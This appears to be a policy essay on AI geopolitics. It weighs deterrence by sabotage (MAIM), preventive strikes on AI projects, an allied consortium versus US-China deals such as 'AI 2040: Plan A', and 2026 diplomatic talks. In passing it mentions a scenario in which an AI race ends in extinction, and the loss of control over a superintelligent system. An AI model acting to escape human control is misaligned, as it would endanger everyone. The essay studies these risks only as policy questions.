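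It is especially hard to judge when an attack would work. The period would begin when the project frightened Beijing and end when the founders had a system that could protect them, and nobody would know either date in advance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume by Kreps, Brundage, Fearon and others, considers whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

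Leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarises its conclusion as being that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This complicates Forethought's suggestion to make political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion might be near, so that they would be readier to create an international project. If leaders in Beijing came to believe the same thing, they would have more reason to attack the project.

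### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to make this danger the basis of a stable peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. If the rival controlled the system, it could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage any state from trying to get ahead this way. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction,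 in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

In nuclear deterrence a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it interrupts a rival's project before the project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it, because a developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

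Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A state that saw a rival preparing one would start with mild interference and increase the pressure if the rival continued. The states would also discuss what each would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that milder sabotage stopped working. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could set up a more reliable system of verification.

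An allied consortium could hardly follow this advice and also carry out the four-step plan. Its founders want a lead that China cannot overcome, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. To follow the advice, the founders would have to let China see their most advanced work and remain able to disrupt it.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

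*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence succeeds partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours preventing superintelligence altogether, explains why AI has no equivalent trigger. Companies hand their research over to AI systems a little at a time, so no single step clearly crosses a line. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, and later improvements can add abilities that even the developer did not foresee.

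The speed-up in AI research that Amodei described in September shows the difficulty, because it was not yet the fully automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because a government knows at once when its power grid fails but might not know that a foreign laboratory had automated its research.

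*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state that cannot see when a rival has crossed a line cannot convincingly threaten to respond. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be blackmail and could itself lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which defends the proposal but does not reduce the danger.

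Sabotage might also fail to do enough damage, though Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. MIRI is more doubtful. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Disabling many kinds of chips in sites with different owners would be harder still, and a developer could restart a spoiled training run from a saved version. In the simulated crises that MIRI's author has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them.

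Many of the measures that protect the consortium's weights from spies would also make it harder to sabotage, whether or not it intended this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. If the consortium became that resistant, Beijing would have no mild way to express alarm.

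Critics and defenders also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if the recursion proved faster. MIRI agrees about the earlier line and suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which outsiders can see. The consortium would cross such a line when it built its first cluster, and many commercial data centres may already have crossed it.

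Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raise the most damaging objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They observe that a state that stopped its project to avoid sabotage would lose roughly as much as if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the attack failed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend resources on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. That makes MAIM a way to slow a determined rival, which is much less than their original promise of deterring any bid for dominance.

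Two RAND papers propose ways to reduce the incentive to attack without relying on such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* (2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to strike the leader. By that logic, the consortium's founders should also want China to have good defences, though few of them would say so publicly.

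### Whether a joint project looks less threatening

Belfield expects an allied project to frighten China less than an American one would, mainly because several governments would struggle to keep a planned surprise attack secret. He adds that China would find it harder to portray a joint project as an illegitimate bid by one country.

Governments have secretly planned surprise attacks together, though. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel agreed to attack Egypt and kept the plan from the United States, their most important ally. Nine founding governments would find it harder to keep a secret than three, but that matters only if the American president needs their consent. In Belfield's design, the United States makes the final decisions and guards the clusters, so the president could use the model in an attack without telling the allies.

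His argument would be stronger under Forethought's design, with its split encryption key and founders' votes, but it would still address only the fear of a sudden attack. A declining power also fears a peace in which its rival can dictate terms, and that fear might grow if the rival were nine governments acting together.

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states judge a threat by the other side's total power, proximity, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. This gives reason to expect a united bloc to look more threatening. Adding allies would increase the project's power and bring it closer to China, since Japan and South Korea are China's neighbours. It would also end China's hope of buying from one member what another refused to sell. Before 1914, many German leaders saw the alliance between France and Russia, and Britain's ties to both, as encirclement.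 Some of them wanted to fight before Russia completed its rearmament, and their fear did not depend on there being a secret plan to attack Germany.

Strict security would make China harder to reassure. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to panics during the Cold War, including the American belief in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. Chinese analysts who knew little about a heavily guarded consortium might similarly overestimate its progress. The founders could tell Beijing more, but a timetable of training runs would also help a saboteur choose when to act.

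A joint project would make missiles a worse option for China, at least if the founders spread the data centres across their territories. To stop the work completely, China would have to attack several countries at once, including two with nuclear weapons. Belfield's plan to put the clusters in the United States would give an attacker fewer targets and fewer enemies.

China could also pressure the allies instead of attacking. Under Forethought's voting rules, any four founders can block a major decision, so Beijing could pressure the most vulnerable governments, for example by delaying their rare-earth licences. That would weaken the project but be much safer than a strike.

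Belfield is probably right that giving allies real control would reduce China's fear of a surprise attack. His claim does not extend to preventive war in general, because the bigger lead that allies are supposed to bring would also make waiting worse for China.

### Three decisions about nuclear programmes

**The United States and China, 1963–64.** President Kennedy was deeply worried about China's nuclear programme and considered stopping it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct the debate, in which American officials examined sabotage, commando raids from Taiwan, a blockade and air attacks. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would help restrain China or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

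According to a State Department study in April 1964, China's bomb would do little to change the balance of power because the United States had vastly more weapons, and an attack would probably do no more than delay the programme. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they were willing to explore joint action with Moscow. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate less likely to start a war.

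China tested its bomb on 16 October. An American intelligence estimate in August had predicted a test after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant that the Americans thought was unfinished. An attack based on such poor information might have missed the most important facilities. The American decision not to attack is only modest reassurance about AI, because officials who expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a much stronger reason to accept the risks of attacking.

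Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and again in August. On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. A Soviet journalist with links to the KGB later wrote in a London newspaper about a possible attack. The US government signalled that a wider war would deeply concern it.

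Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union seriously intended to attack China or wanted to force it to negotiate. China feared an attack enough to disperse its leaders. It had already tested a hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet Union could not rule out nuclear retaliation. The threats helped bring about border talks in October, but China kept its nuclear programme and soon improved its relations with the United States. If China threatened the consortium, it might also bring about negotiations but fail to stop the project, and it might drive wavering allies closer to the United States.

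On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The government believed it had to strike soon, before the reactor began operating, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material. Earlier sabotage in France had damaged parts of the reactor without ending the project. Iraq was at war with Iran and had little ability to retaliate.

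The raid achieved its immediate aim, but in the longer term it probably had the opposite effect to the one Israel wanted. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without having firmly decided to make one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. It continued until the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors found far more than foreign governments had expected. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might have got a bomb sooner with the reactor intact. But the secret programme had almost no outside scrutiny, unlike the reactor, which outside inspectors and French technicians were watching.

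If China destroyed some of the consortium's data centres, the surviving researchers could likewise continue at protected sites, with more money and less concern for China's interests. China would also be attacking a much stronger victim, since the United States could retaliate more severely than any of the three targets could have.

### Adding a strike to the model

The earlier join-or-race calculation, in which exclusion is worth 0, can also include a strike. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of restoring parity, parity is worth 50 to China, and striking lowers China's payoff by 40 whether or not it works. The strike is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 5. With the earlier invented values for racing and membership, the choices compare as follows.

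| Chance of catching up | Value of racing | Value of a strike | Better choice if China does not join | Trust needed for joining to be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | Strike | More than 25% |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | Equal | More than 25% |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | Race | More than 50% |
| 20% | 15 | 5 | Race | More than 75% |

Tighter chip controls help the founders only up to a point. If they reduce China's chance of catching up from 20% to 10%, the trust it needs to join falls from 75% to 25%. Reducing the chance to 5% does not lower the requirement further, because China's best alternative to joining would then be a strike rather than a race. If China's trust in the founders was below 25%, the tighter controls would lead it to attack instead of race.

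The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table's fourth row, China loses 20 if the founders break their promises or if its own race or strike fails, because it expects the founders would then dominate it.

| Assumption | Value of the attack | The attack beats racing when the chance of catching up is | Trust needed to prefer joining to attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | Below 10% | More than 25% |
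| A strike costs 30 | 15 | Below 20% | More than 75% |
| A strike has an 80% chance of success | 0 | Below 5%, but doing nothing is as good | Any chance at all |
| Exclusion is worth −20 | 3 | Below about 23% | More than 57.5% |
| Covert sabotage costs 5 and has a 30% chance of success | 10 | Below 15% | More than 50% |

Both main numbers in the original case probably make a missile strike look better than it is. A 90% chance of restoring parity is hard to reconcile with MIRI's doubts about reaching every site, and Osirak suggests that parity might not last. Deducting 40 for the strike's consequences also allows little for the risk of nuclear war. If Beijing valued such a war at −500, an extra 1% chance of it would lower the strike's value by 5, to zero.

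Fear of domination, by contrast, makes an excluded power more likely to strike. It slightly lowers the value of a strike, because failure would be worse, but it lowers the value of racing or joining much more. The founders could reduce that fear with protections that would hold even if they broke their other promises, such as keeping chips in a third country, as Patell and Guest propose.

Covert sabotage usually fails, but it is still a better option for China than a missile strike because China would lose so little by trying it. China could also do it while racing the consortium or after joining it, so the founders should expect spoiled training runs long before missiles.

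## Starting with allies or starting with China

The dangers of racing, sabotage and attack arise largely because the four-step plan leaves China outside until the founders are ahead. Some authors would instead have the United States and China agree on limits to AI development first, with other governments joining afterwards.

An allied agreement would probably be quicker to reach, since the allies already share defence commitments and some export rules. It would also give the United States more to bargain with. Anthropic argues that the democracies are most likely to engage China successfully on safety if they are clearly ahead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's dependence on foreign markets as an opening for a coalition, so the allies might bargain with access to customers as well as access to chips. The paper also warns that China could disrupt their plans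 by withholding raw materials, magnets and batteries.

The drawback of starting with allies is the delay. While the allies negotiated over shares and votes, China would keep building its chip industry and recruiting members for WAICO. By the time the founders invited China to join, there might be two supply chains, two sets of technical standards, and companies on both sides that profited from the division.

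Talks with China would address the race directly. The United States and China together have more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, so they could slow frontier development almost everywhere by restricting their own companies. But the two governments would need inspections that worked even if each expected the other to cheat.

A lead also makes the two governments want different deals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0, that the effort and danger of racing subtract 10 for each country, and that an agreement to stay level is worth 50 to each. If each has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 40, so both prefer the agreement. If the United States has an 80% chance, racing is worth 70 to it and 10 to China, so only China prefers the agreement. Both would still prefer an 80-20 split to racing, and junior membership is a deal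 of that kind, but an agreement to stay level would be easier to enforce because each side could still hurt the other.

Washington might accept a tie despite a large lead if it thought the race was dangerous enough. If racing reduced the United States' payoff by 40 instead of 10, it would prefer a tie as long as its chance of winning was below 90%. President Trump does not seem to see it this way. In September he said the United States was at least a year ahead, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

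### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The fullest plan for starting with China is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in extinction or in rule by a tiny group. Its new scenario, Plan A, describes what it thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* also considers four alternatives, of which Plan B is the closest to an allied consortium. According to SmarterX, that plan is to fight China with a coalition led by the United States.

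*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the deal could work without trust:

1. Both governments order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.
2. They locate the chips that already exist, using sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, which the other side may inspect and monitor. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
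4. They set a common ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it for both countries at the same time.

Companies would keep training models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work out how to make AI beyond that level safe.

Data centres that trained frontier models would have to publish their methods, though data centres that served customers could stay private. Outside researchers could then spot dangerous practices, and no company would gain much by racing to a secret discovery. An allied consortium would instead keep its methods secret to protect its lead.

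Open research would also help anyone who had hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 30,000. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, Forethought's limit, in a little over two and a half years. The plan tries to keep such a project behind by getting most progress from ever larger training runs, which a developer with few chips cannot copy.

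The 98.5% figure looks too high because of smuggling. Smugglers had brought in about a third of China's compute, and Nvidia's sales records would not show who ended up with those chips. If inspectors missed only a tenth of them, more than 3% of China's compute would be hidden.

If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computers that the other had built under it, either by triggering a kill switch or by attacking sites within easy reach. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Unlike in deterrence by sabotage, both governments agree in advance to be vulnerable. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the arrangement could cause the attack it is supposed to prevent. Exposed data centres would not survive a first strike as nuclear missiles on submarines would, so in a crisis or a false alarm each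 side might rush to destroy the other's computers before losing its own.

A breakdown of the deal would also hurt the two sides unequally. If each kept the chips it had before the deal, the United States would regain its old advantage, so it would have less reason than China to preserve the deal.

### How Plan A treats the allies

| | Forethought's consortium | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement | Between the United States and eight allies | Between the United States and China |
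| Who trains frontier models | One joint project | Companies in several countries, below a common ceiling |
| Research methods | Secret | Public |
| Lead over China | As large as the project can make it | None intended |
| Allies' role | Founders with votes | Observers with little real vote |
| China's role | Invited later | Equal partner from the start |

Alexander describes the countries with important chip companies, other than the United States and China, as client states with very little independence. Other governments would join later, follow the rules, and receive data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. He considers even this a courtesy, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI.

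That underestimates how much Plan A depends on the allies. Its first step, joint control of new chips, requires the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A Dutch government that had given up sales to China at Washington's request would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at ASML under an agreement it had not helped write. Friedman criticises the plan for putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, treating both countries merely as convenient sites.

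Still, allies might do better economically under Plan A than their lack of votes suggests. Because research would be open, Mistral or a Japanese company could catch up with the leaders, whereas Forethought's treaty would bar them from training frontier models outside the joint project.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to carry it out. Even if they did, the deal could fall apart, which Alexander considers the biggest risk of moving too slowly. He points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. He concludes that the United States and China should solve the safety problem within a decade or two, before their agreement collapses too.

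### Rivals who united against a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate if they face a serious enough danger. It lists seven examples, from Athens and Sparta allying against Persia to the Western powers and the Soviet Union allying against Nazi Germany. The essay supports a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI research and would verify each other's compliance.

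MIRI considers it plausible that one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some companies and states would still want to build it, so the coalition would have to make that impossible. MIRI expects this to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of American national output.

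The historical cases match only partly, because the enemy was usually a foreign army that had already attacked. Stalin joined forces with Britain after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Two years earlier, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had all seen the danger but failed to agree on an alliance, and Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler instead. Governments that waited for equally clear proof that superintelligence is dangerous might get it too late to act.

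A government would also gain much more by cheating on an AI agreement than by cheating on a wartime alliance. An ally that held back its troops in 1943 saved lives and money, but it could not acquire Germany's power by doing so. A government that secretly continued its AI programme might win the race outright, so the agreement needs far more inspection than an alliance does.

MIRI lists only rivals who did unite, so its examples cannot show how often rivals unite against a common danger. Several of the alliances were also fragile, which matters because a halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottoman Empire in 1573, two years after its coalition with Spain won the Battle of Lepanto. China's Nationalists attacked a Communist army in January 1941 while both were fighting Japan.

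MIRI concedes that critics could call the AI threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat, but it expects the danger to become clearer with time. If it does, the best chance for a deal with Beijing may come after an alarming accident, and the two governments would need to have the inspection technology ready by then.

### Giving rivals shares instead of membership

China could also have a stake in AGI without joining a consortium. Under the open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including those of rival states. The host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. It would lose more by breaking this promise if the data centres were spread across several countries.

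A company can divide votes differently from profits. Ordinary shares could carry one vote each, while special shares, reserved for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, could carry 10 or 1,000. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares, 99 special shares with 10 votes each and one special share with 1,000. If Chinese investors bought 200 ordinary shares, they would receive 20% of the profits but have only about 7% of the votes.

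The main advantage of this approach is that it needs no new international body, because company law already exists and foreigners already own parts of many American companies. The approach would also make losing the race less painful for China. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this means lower enmity, which gives both sides less reason to take risks.

But shareholders would not have to stop training their own models or admit inspectors. One concession in the case for open global investment is that China might run a rival project even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect its ownership. China also has good reason for distrust, because the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Shares could therefore be part of the payment in a larger deal, but China could not rely on them in a conflict, when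 it would most need protection.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first, though officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names mistrust and competition as the main obstacles.

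A few days later Trump and Xi met in Washington and endorsed the idea. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

VOA reported that by mid-November the notification mechanism was still not working and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

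Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human should always take part in a decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

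On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a surprising change from his earlier remarks. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

All this falls far short of Plan A. A promise to keep humans in charge of military operations is easy to make, and an outsider could hardly check whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's. It also doesn't limit how powerful a model either country may train. An incident channel is more useful, because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they did not limit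 their long-range missiles until 1972. Plan A allows less than three years for a much more intrusive agreement.

### Pursuing both at once

The United States tried both approaches in one week of November. It signed the San Francisco Declaration with its partners on the 15th and tightened chip controls on the 16th, and Trump met Xi on the 19th. The meeting went ahead despite China's protests, so pressure and talks can at least coexist.

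NATO did something similar in December 1979. It decided to station 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, but returned in 1985. Two years later, the superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that range. The allies had consulted one another throughout, and Moscow knew what it could get in return for concessions. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, so the missile deployment does not fully explain the agreement.

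Chip controls could help in talks with China if Beijing knew what would get them lifted. November's rule does not appear to include any relief in return for safety limits. The allies would also have to agree on what to relax, since an American offer to ease controls on chipmaking machines would mean little if the Dutch kept theirs. If China believed the controls would stay whatever it did, they would only give it more reason to build its own chips.

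Talks with Beijing could help the allies by lowering the risk of war and letting a joint project pause without falling behind. But they would damage the coalition if Washington traded away export controls that the allies had given up sales to support, as it did in 2025 when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Allies would also contribute less if they expected to end up as Plan A's observers. Washington could ease both concerns by consulting the allies before each round of talks.

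Trump added a different obstacle on 20 November, when he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, the allies could not host American computers in exchange for access to models, and Forethought's project could not divide its computers between countries if an American company built them. The United States also could not follow Plan A's suggestion to put data centres in Mongolia.

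The two approaches need not conflict while governments are only bringing the chip supply under control, because both Plan A and an allied consortium require that. They conflict once the allies start using their chips to build a lead. A joint project could still operate below a ceiling agreed with China, for example by doing safety research, but it could not also try to reach AGI first. Washington can therefore postpone the choice for a while, but the longer it waits while its lead grows, the less likely it is to accept a tie.
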